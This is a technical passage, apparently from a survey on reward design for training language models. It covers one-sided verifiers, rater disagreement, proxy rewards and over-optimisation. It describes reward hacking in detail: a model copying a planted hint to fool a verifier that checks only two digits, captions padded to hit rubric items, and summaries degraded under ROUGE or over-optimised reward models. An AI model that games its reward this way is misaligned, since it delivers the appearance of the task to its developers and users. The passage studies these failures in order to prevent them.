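Most of these checks are better at finding faults than at confirming quality. A caption that gives the wrong colour for a raincoat is inaccurate, but one that gives the right colour may still be useless. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-sided verifiability. A failed check is strong evidence of a fault, while a pass only means that the check found none.

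A pass can be surprisingly weak evidence. If a share $g$ of outputs is good, and the check passes all of those but catches only a share $r$ of the bad ones, then the share of passing outputs that are bad is

$$\frac{(1-g)(1-r)}{g+(1-g)(1-r)}$$

Suppose 20% of summaries are good, and the check rejects half of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Two thirds of the summaries that pass are still bad, and GRPO would reinforce all of the passing summaries equally.

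Xu and colleagues measured how often three kinds of check were right. For code, they used the few tests published with each problem instead of the full set. For logic puzzles, a program checked that the answer had the right format and used permitted values, but ignored the clues. For mathematics, the model looked for errors in its own solutions. Rejections by the code tests and the puzzle program were always right, because a correct answer can't fail those checks, and about 96% of the smaller model's rejections in mathematics were right. Between 20% and 78% of accepted answers were wrong.

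Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), trains only on the failures. For each prompt, the policy writes $G = 16$ answers, of which $c$ pass. The answers that pass get no push in either direction. The algorithm makes the failed ones less probable by minimising

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{failed}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

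The logarithm weakens the push on an answer that is already much less probable under the policy than under the reference model. At the team's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the push halves once the answer is about 59,000 times less probable, which isn't extreme for an output thousands of tokens long. Making a wrong answer less probable also moves its probability to other answers, and if all 16 failed, there is no reason to expect those others to be better. The factor $c/G$ is then zero, so the prompt has no effect. The factor is largest when most answers passed, so failures get the strongest push when the policy already has plenty of alternatives that the check didn't reject.

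The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The last three columns give the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was really correct.

| Task | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TACO (code) | 64.5% | 87.9% | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 24.0% | 89.2% | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
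| CodeContests (code) | 20.7% | 91.3% | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic) | 73.0% | 34.8% | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 46.3% | 12.5% | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

NOPO beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, but gained least on OlympiadBench, where the check detected few of the wrong answers. With the larger Qwen3-8B, NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO on OlympiadBench.

The scores in the table need some caution because they come from the same problems the models trained on, although training used only the partial checks. A test on new problems is more convincing. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5% on three other code benchmarks, against 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model. NOPO's advantage also depends on having many attempts. With a single attempt per CodeContests problem, GRPO solved 37.2% and NOPO only 26.9%, slightly more than the untrained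 model's 25.0%.

All the tests were on code, logic and mathematics, and the method may work less well for captions. "People outdoors" is true of the market photograph, so a fact-check wouldn't reject it. A policy that learned only from proven faults could drift towards vague captions like that, so a developer would probably also need to reward captions for being useful.

### How far people agree

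Developers usually turn to human judgment for whatever the checks leave over. People agree on some of it, but often not much.

In the OpenAI experiment, labelers agreed with each other on which of two summaries was better 72% of the time, and the researchers did so 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, which is worrying for GRPO because it always compares outputs from one policy.

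Agreement also depends on which quality people are judging. On a set of news summaries, *Rating Roulette* reports an alpha among experts of 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Readers of the bus summaries would likewise easily agree that both are accurate but struggle to agree on which facts matter. *SummEval* (2020), which collected the ratings, raised overall expert agreement to 0.71 with a second round, but experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

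**Medical answers.** *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a written criterion. Most cases had only two raters, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

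The physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt left out information or was unclear, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference (13.4%). It seems that doctors agree more easily on how to answer a question medicine hasn't settled than on how to answer a patient they know too little about. Asking for the missing details might therefore help, although missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

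In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared chat responses. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Differences in length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements they examined, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24% in the two datasets. For example, when someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one annotator may want 350 words of considerations and another may want 50.

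Trained experts also disagree in this way. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies to distressed users on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies involving suicide or hallucinations than about those involving ADHD.

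Raters can agree much more on narrower questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about safety. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77. They worked for the same company and received feedback along the way, so other clinicians might agree less. The result still supports splitting a judgment into specific criteria, as rubrics do. It shows that clinicians can agree on what a chatbot did, but it is weaker evidence about whether the chatbot helped.

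### What a single score hides

A single score can't show whether raters made random mistakes, lacked information or held different standards. More raters help with random mistakes, but averaging different standards can produce a score that no rater agrees with. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study wanted replies to state that they came from an AI, and gave 92% of them a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When that psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which fits neither psychiatrist's view of what a chatbot should do.

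Reward model scores also obscure the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label instead of just the majority's.

GRPO can magnify small differences in score because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four captions score 7.0 and four score 7.1, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. A difference too small for raters to agree on then influences training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in mathematics.

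### Partial agreement can still train a model

Human judgments are still useful for training. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, even though their labelers agreed only 72% of the time. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate summaries. Including even the labels that labelers were unsure about worked better than leaving them out.

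If every comparison has a right answer and two labelers make independent mistakes, 72% agreement means each is right about 83% of the time. On the same assumptions, a majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The team measured 77%, so much of the disagreement in this experiment could have been random error.

Training on pass/fail rewards can also tolerate many random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this with a quantity $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the share of bad outputs that pass and the share of good outputs that fail. When $J$ is above zero, the policy should still learn, and the errors mostly just slow it down. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on code by varying both error rates. The best reward was 0.892 with both at 5%, 0.869 with both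 at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdict is random. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little.

But these results are for random errors, and differences in taste aren't random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas a policy can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern, sometimes until its performance collapses. A shared preference for longer answers can produce such a pattern. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation. After correcting for length, they found that people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

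## Proxy rewards and over-optimisation

A policy can exploit flaws in rubrics, reference texts and weak test suites, as well as a shared preference for longer answers. The harm depends on which outputs the reward scores incorrectly, how often the policy produces them and how long training lasts.

### What the terms mean

A proxy reward is the score that training uses in place of the target quality, which is what the designers want from an output. For example, the proxy reward for a caption might be the number of listed facts it mentions. A policy can then raise its score by padding captions with every visible object, which doesn't help readers. Gaining proxy reward through outputs that don't serve the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

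Over-optimisation is training past the point where target quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. A policy can hack its reward on a few prompts while improving on most others, so some hacking can occur without over-optimisation. Developers need a separate measure of quality to find the turning point, because the proxy reward rises both before and after it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

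$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the target quality, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the outputs worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it than another is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

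Even the safer proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. One that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy but lower for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that can act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. A language model is a policy of this kind, since it samples its outputs. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. But training adjusts probabilities continuously, so this result offers little assurance in practice.

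Almost any proxy for captions or conversation is therefore hackable. But the definition requires only that there be two policies where the one with higher proxy reward has lower true reward, and training may never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. A run that gained ten points of quality and then lost four would count as over-optimised, but not as reward hacking under this definition.

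### Three sources of divergence

A proxy reward can diverge from the target quality in three ways:

- **Misgrading.** The grader misapplies the standard. A rubric asks whether a caption mentions the sign in the market photograph, and a model judge ticks the box for a caption that doesn't.
- **Omission.** The standard leaves something out. A checker correctly confirms every figure in a summary of the free-bus report, but no criterion requires the summary to mention the cost.
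- **Shift.** Training produces outputs unlike the examples behind the grader. A reward model has learned from short answers that more detail is better, and the policy starts to write answers ten times as long.

Each problem needs a different fix. A more accurate judge reduces misgrading but doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Omissions require new criteria, and shift requires new labels on the policy's current outputs. The three problems also interact, because a judge may make few mistakes on ordinary captions but many on the strange ones that appear late in training.

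### How a small error rate can grow

Suppose 10% of a policy's summaries are good, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, it accepts the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones. The verifier classifies 95.5% of the summaries correctly, but even before training starts, 31% of the summaries it accepts are bad.

GRPO gives all 145 the same advantage, so what happens next depends on how likely the policy is to produce each one. Suppose the 45 bad summaries are all versions of one stock answer that repeats the report's opening paragraph, while the good ones come in 20 kinds, each with a probability of 0.5%. In the simplest model of this kind of training, each output has its own logit, an adjustable number that sets its probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logit grows at a rate equal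 to the output's probability times its advantage. The stock answer starts nine times as probable as any one kind of good summary, so its logit rises nine times as fast, and the gap in probability keeps widening.

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the figures below. The calculation assumes that the rejected summaries are so varied that training barely changes any single summary's logit.

| Accepted | Good | Bad but accepted | Bad share of accepted |
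| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.5% (start) | 10.0% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 43.5% | 87% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 88.7% | 99% |

The reward rises throughout while good summaries nearly disappear. If the arrangement is reversed, with one kind of good summary starting at 10% and nine kinds of bad ones at 0.5% each, the bad share of passing summaries falls from 31% to 5.5% by the time half of all summaries pass. *Rate or Fate?* derives a similar winner-takes-all pattern for GRPO, in which the correct output that was most probable at the start comes to dominate the others.

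Real models share parameters between outputs, so the probabilities of similar summaries rise and fall together, and the numbers would differ from those in the example. The example is still worrying for open-ended tasks, where a bland stock answer is often easier to produce than a good one written for the prompt.

The example also depends on the verifier accepting the same bad summary every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by making a systematic flaw less reliable. Training collapsed when one flaw always worked. When the flaw worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the flaw, and learning was close to ideal.

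### A planted flaw and a natural one

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced this kind of failure in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them, and the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint in which the last two digits are right but the first ten contain an error, so a model that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

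Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers that the verifier would reject (40%). They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, on just 320 responses in total. These are the average results on test prompts over five runs:

| | Accepted | Correct | Wrong share of accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
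| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

A second mixture, with fewer rejected answers, gave the same pattern, and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The team set up the conditions for this result by putting the exploit in every prompt, teaching the model to use it, and starting from a point where most accepted answers were already wrong. The experiment shows how quickly a policy can stop giving correct answers that it could already produce, but not how often this happens in ordinary training or whether a model would discover such an exploit without help.

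The starting mixture also mattered in their simpler simulations. When half of the accepted outputs were initially wrong, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, both reward and correctness improved until the simulation ended.

Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for when the wrong share of accepted outputs grows. Let $G$ be the correct outputs, $H$ the wrong ones that pass and $N$ the rejected ones. For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which a small parameter change most increases the logarithm of the group's total probability, and $q$ is the wrong share of accepted outputs. Under exact gradient training, and if the verifier never rejects a correct output, $q$ grows whenever

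$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 \;>\;0$$

The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so wrong outputs can make further wrong outputs more likely. The first term can be positive or negative. It is negative if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour correct answers over the exploit, and it can then outweigh the second term. In that case, the model may still learn the task despite the flawed verifier.

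They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, outputs and verdicts would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Somebody has to check some accepted outputs in another way. When the team checked a quarter of the accepted outputs, about 72 labels per run, and used the results to correct the training, the model reached 95.2% correctness.

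*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied reward flaws that nobody had introduced deliberately. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks with two different rewards, using five runs of 400 GRPO steps for each. One reward used the original three or so tests per task, and the other used about 105 extra ones. On new problems, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 percentage points better. With the original tests, wrong programs earned reward from the start of training, but their share didn't grow. It also stayed flat in a second model family and declined in a third.

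Trivial errors don't explain this, since the paper's audit found real bugs in about 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. But the 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different, so the policy may have had no stock answer to settle on. Both results fit the worked example, and persistent errors seem most dangerous when a single easy output can exploit them on many prompts. The models were small and the runs fairly short, so the results offer only limited reassurance about larger models.

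### The curves of 2022

Because a reward model gives a graded score, researchers can ask how far a policy can raise that score before quality falls. Measuring quality throughout many runs would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treating its score, called the gold score, as the measure of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on preference labels it generated, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy.

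They optimised against the proxy in two ways, by best-of-$n$ selection and by reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy generates $n$ outputs and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, without further training. For both methods, they measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for $n$ = 1,000 and 10 for $n$ = 60,000.

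The gold score, which they set to 0 at the start, rose and then fell. With constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data, these are the curves:

| Method | Gold score at distance $d$ | Peak | Back to the starting level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-$n$ | $d\,(a-b\,d)$ | $d=a/(2b)$ | $d=a/b$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d\,(a-b\log d)$ | $d=e^{a/b-1}$ | $d=e^{a/b}$ |

Each curve peaks where its slope equals zero. The slope is $a-2bd$ for best-of-$n$ and $a-b-b\log d$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ loses all its gains at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so developers can't use the KL divergence to compare the two methods. The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

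Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

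Random misgrading can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy is the target quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of real quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Progress is slower than the score suggests, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore put the fall down mainly to shift, as the policy's outputs move away from those in the proxy's training data.

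The setup uses a gold model as a stand-in for human judgment and treats its preferences as exactly what people want, so it can't measure what the gold model misses. For example, on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about a pothole, which was worse than "A sponge", but the gold model scored it higher, at 0.55.

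### What later work has confirmed and changed

Later evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods' win rates, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well.

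Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the possible gain in quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K,\ \log M)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among the starting policy's outputs. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, because the data don't contain enough information to choose better outputs. More data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

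They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The trend also held when they added random errors to a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy. Nobody can yet use the rule to decide when to stop a GRPO run on human preferences, and the constants from 2022 come from reward models that are long out of date.

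The 2022 curve also implies that retraining the reward model on fresh outputs should help. If developers split a run into $k$ equal rounds and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

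### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

Two reward models can make equally many mistakes and still have very different effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the mistakes that matter most are those among the highest-scoring outputs. Their argument starts from the policy that best balances a reward $r$ against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. It gives each output a probability proportional to

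$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because of the exponential, a weak penalty concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outputs. At $\beta=0.1$, a score of 1.0 multiplies an output's probability by 148 times as much as a score of 0.5 does. Scoring errors on low-scoring outputs hardly matter, since the policy almost stops producing them.

To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues assume that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's outputs, and that the proxy only reorders these values. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of an output with proxy score $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

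$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The formula can be used to compare two flawed proxies, one that reverses the order of the best half of outputs and one that reverses the worst half. Both misrank the same number of pairs. At $\beta=0.1$, average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.90 with either a perfect reward or the proxy that reverses the worst half, but only to 0.60 with the proxy that reverses the best half. As the penalty weakens, average quality under the proxy that reverses the best half first rises to about 0.63 and then falls back towards 0.50, which is over-optimisation.

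The weight depends on the proxy's score, not the true quality, so a terrible summary that gets a top score does more damage than a good summary that the proxy slightly underrates. The assumptions also require any two equally good outputs to get the same score. This leaves out a common problem, since a real judge may score one of them higher because of, for example, its headings.

They address this by writing rubrics that can separate excellent answers from very good ones. A small policy rarely produces excellent answers, so they collect them from stronger models. A reward model trained on these examples may learn superficial features of the stronger models' style, whereas a rubric scores only the stated criteria. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for each prompt, then repeatedly compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or refines criteria to separate them. For one medical prompt, two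 very good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on these rubrics, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded answers against the criteria. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, and the last column shows how often rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's judgements on pairs of high-quality answers.

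| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement on high-quality pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In longer runs, the policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later. Agreement on high-quality pairs stayed below 50%, partly because ties counted as errors.

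GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the criteria. These scores rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. The results support putting effort into distinguishing among excellent answers, but this doesn't directly stop a policy from producing poor answers that satisfy every criterion.

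### When a flawed reward still helps

A flawed reward can improve a policy if training stops before quality peaks, or if the reward's errors are mostly random. Shang and colleagues identify further cases by examining which outputs become more likely during training. Their proofs use a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, but they also ran experiments on language models.

Underrating an output usually does no harm if the output wasn't among the best anyway. An output that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability, and how far below makes little difference. For example, if the average is 5, a judge that gives a dull summary 1 out of 10 when it deserves 3 does no damage.

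Some underrating helps training. If a mediocre output is much more probable than the best one, the policy can shift towards it first and take a very long time to move on. Giving the mediocre output a low score prevents this. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit for partly correct answers can slow learning for this reason, if the policy is much more likely to produce those answers than fully correct ones. A true but vague caption such as "People outdoors" could delay training in the same way, and a reward that treated it as a failure might work better than one that scored it fairly.

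Errors about very improbable outputs also matter little at first, even if the reward badly overrates them, because the policy rarely produces them. But they may become serious in a longer run. Shang and colleagues guarantee that such an error has almost no effect only if the outputs' starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

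## Rewards computed from a reference text, with summarisation as the test

One substitute for a correctness check is to measure how closely an output resembles a reference text that somebody has already written. The comparison takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, so it fits easily into the RLVR training loop. Researchers were training summarisers this way years before the term RLVR existed, and they found early that the main problem is that a policy's summaries can get worse even as they become more similar to the reference.

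### What ROUGE measures

The usual comparison for summaries is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It counts what an output and the reference have in common. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If an output $y$ and a reference $y^*$ share $m$ items, then

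$$P=\frac{m}{|y|},\qquad R=\frac{m}{|y^*|},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $|y|$ and $|y^*|$ are the numbers of words (or pairs, for ROUGE-2) in each text. Precision $P$ falls when the output adds words that the reference lacks, and recall $R$ falls when it leaves words out. Papers usually report $F$ multiplied by 100.

Suppose the reference is the first summary of the free-bus report, "Free buses raised passenger numbers by 18% in a year." It has ten words and nine pairs. Here are three other outputs:

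| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Free buses cut passenger numbers by 18% in a year." | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| "Scrapping fares lifted ridership almost a fifth within twelve months." | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| The reference with its words in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The first output is false, but it differs from the reference by only one word. The second is a good paraphrase, but it shares only the word "a" with the reference. If these two made up a GRPO group with ROUGE-L as the reward, the false summary would get an advantage of +1 and the paraphrase −1. The other true summary of the report, about the overspend and the people who used to walk, would score almost as low as the paraphrase because it covers different facts from the reference.

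Errors like these partly average out when researchers use ROUGE to compare two systems over thousands of articles, but in training the policy moves towards whichever outputs ROUGE scores too highly.

### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, showed this clearly. They worked at Salesforce with a small recurrent network, trained on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first trained it to imitate the reference summaries, then switched to reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary $y^s$ by sampling and another, $\hat y$, by taking the most probable word at each step. Training then minimised

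$$L_{\mathrm{RL}}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t},x)$$

Minimising this loss makes the sampled summary more probable if it scores higher than the other summary, and less probable if it scores lower. The other summary is a baseline, like the group mean in GRPO.

The team also tried a mixed loss, $\gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{ML}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{ML}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984 mainly because the two losses have very different sizes, so imitation still mattered despite its small weight. Five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 for 100 test articles.

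| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It still scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. The fragments probably helped, since they add words likely to be in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalise broken sentences. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

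Mixing imitation into the training made the summaries readable, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to fluent text, but they could still be false. The mixed model's summary of the same article includes the statement that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", although Button never started the race.

### Replacing the reference with preferences

Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used reference summaries only for a first stage of imitation. Their dataset had 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. After the imitation stage, they trained with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries and 20% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation.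 People preferred the policies trained with the reward model, but these scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation models.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched the labelers' choices on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models, but only about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on preferences, which is no better than chance. The reward model still matched their choices 62% of the time. It was also much better at detecting false summaries. Swapping two names in a summary leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, but when the team swapped the roles of the people, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

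But the reward model failed too when the team optimised hard against it. They trained a series of policies against an early version, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, as in the later over-optimisation curves, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries people liked less. The over-optimised summary of a post about a landlord who won't repair a fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the other published samples use the same odd phrases, whatever the post is about, although they keep its rough gist.

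The team compared the two rewards using best-of-$n$ selection, for $n$ up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. Over-optimisation therefore affects both kinds of reward, but a learned preference score allows much more improvement before quality declines.

### The probability of the reference

Newer methods compare an output with the reference without counting shared words. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy's own probabilities, on the assumption that good reasoning makes the right answer easier to predict. Their reward works as follows:

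1. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ and then an answer.
2. The program removes the answer and puts the reference answer $y^*$ in its place.
3. The policy reads the edited text and assigns a probability to each token of the reference.
4. The reward $r$ is the average of those probabilities.
5. The program works out the same average $r'$ with no reasoning in front of the reference, and subtracts it.

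In symbols,

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}),\qquad \hat r=\mathrm{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1)$$

The subtraction removes credit for references that are easy to predict anyway. Training also skips prompts whose outputs all get similar rewards, using a threshold that changes over time.

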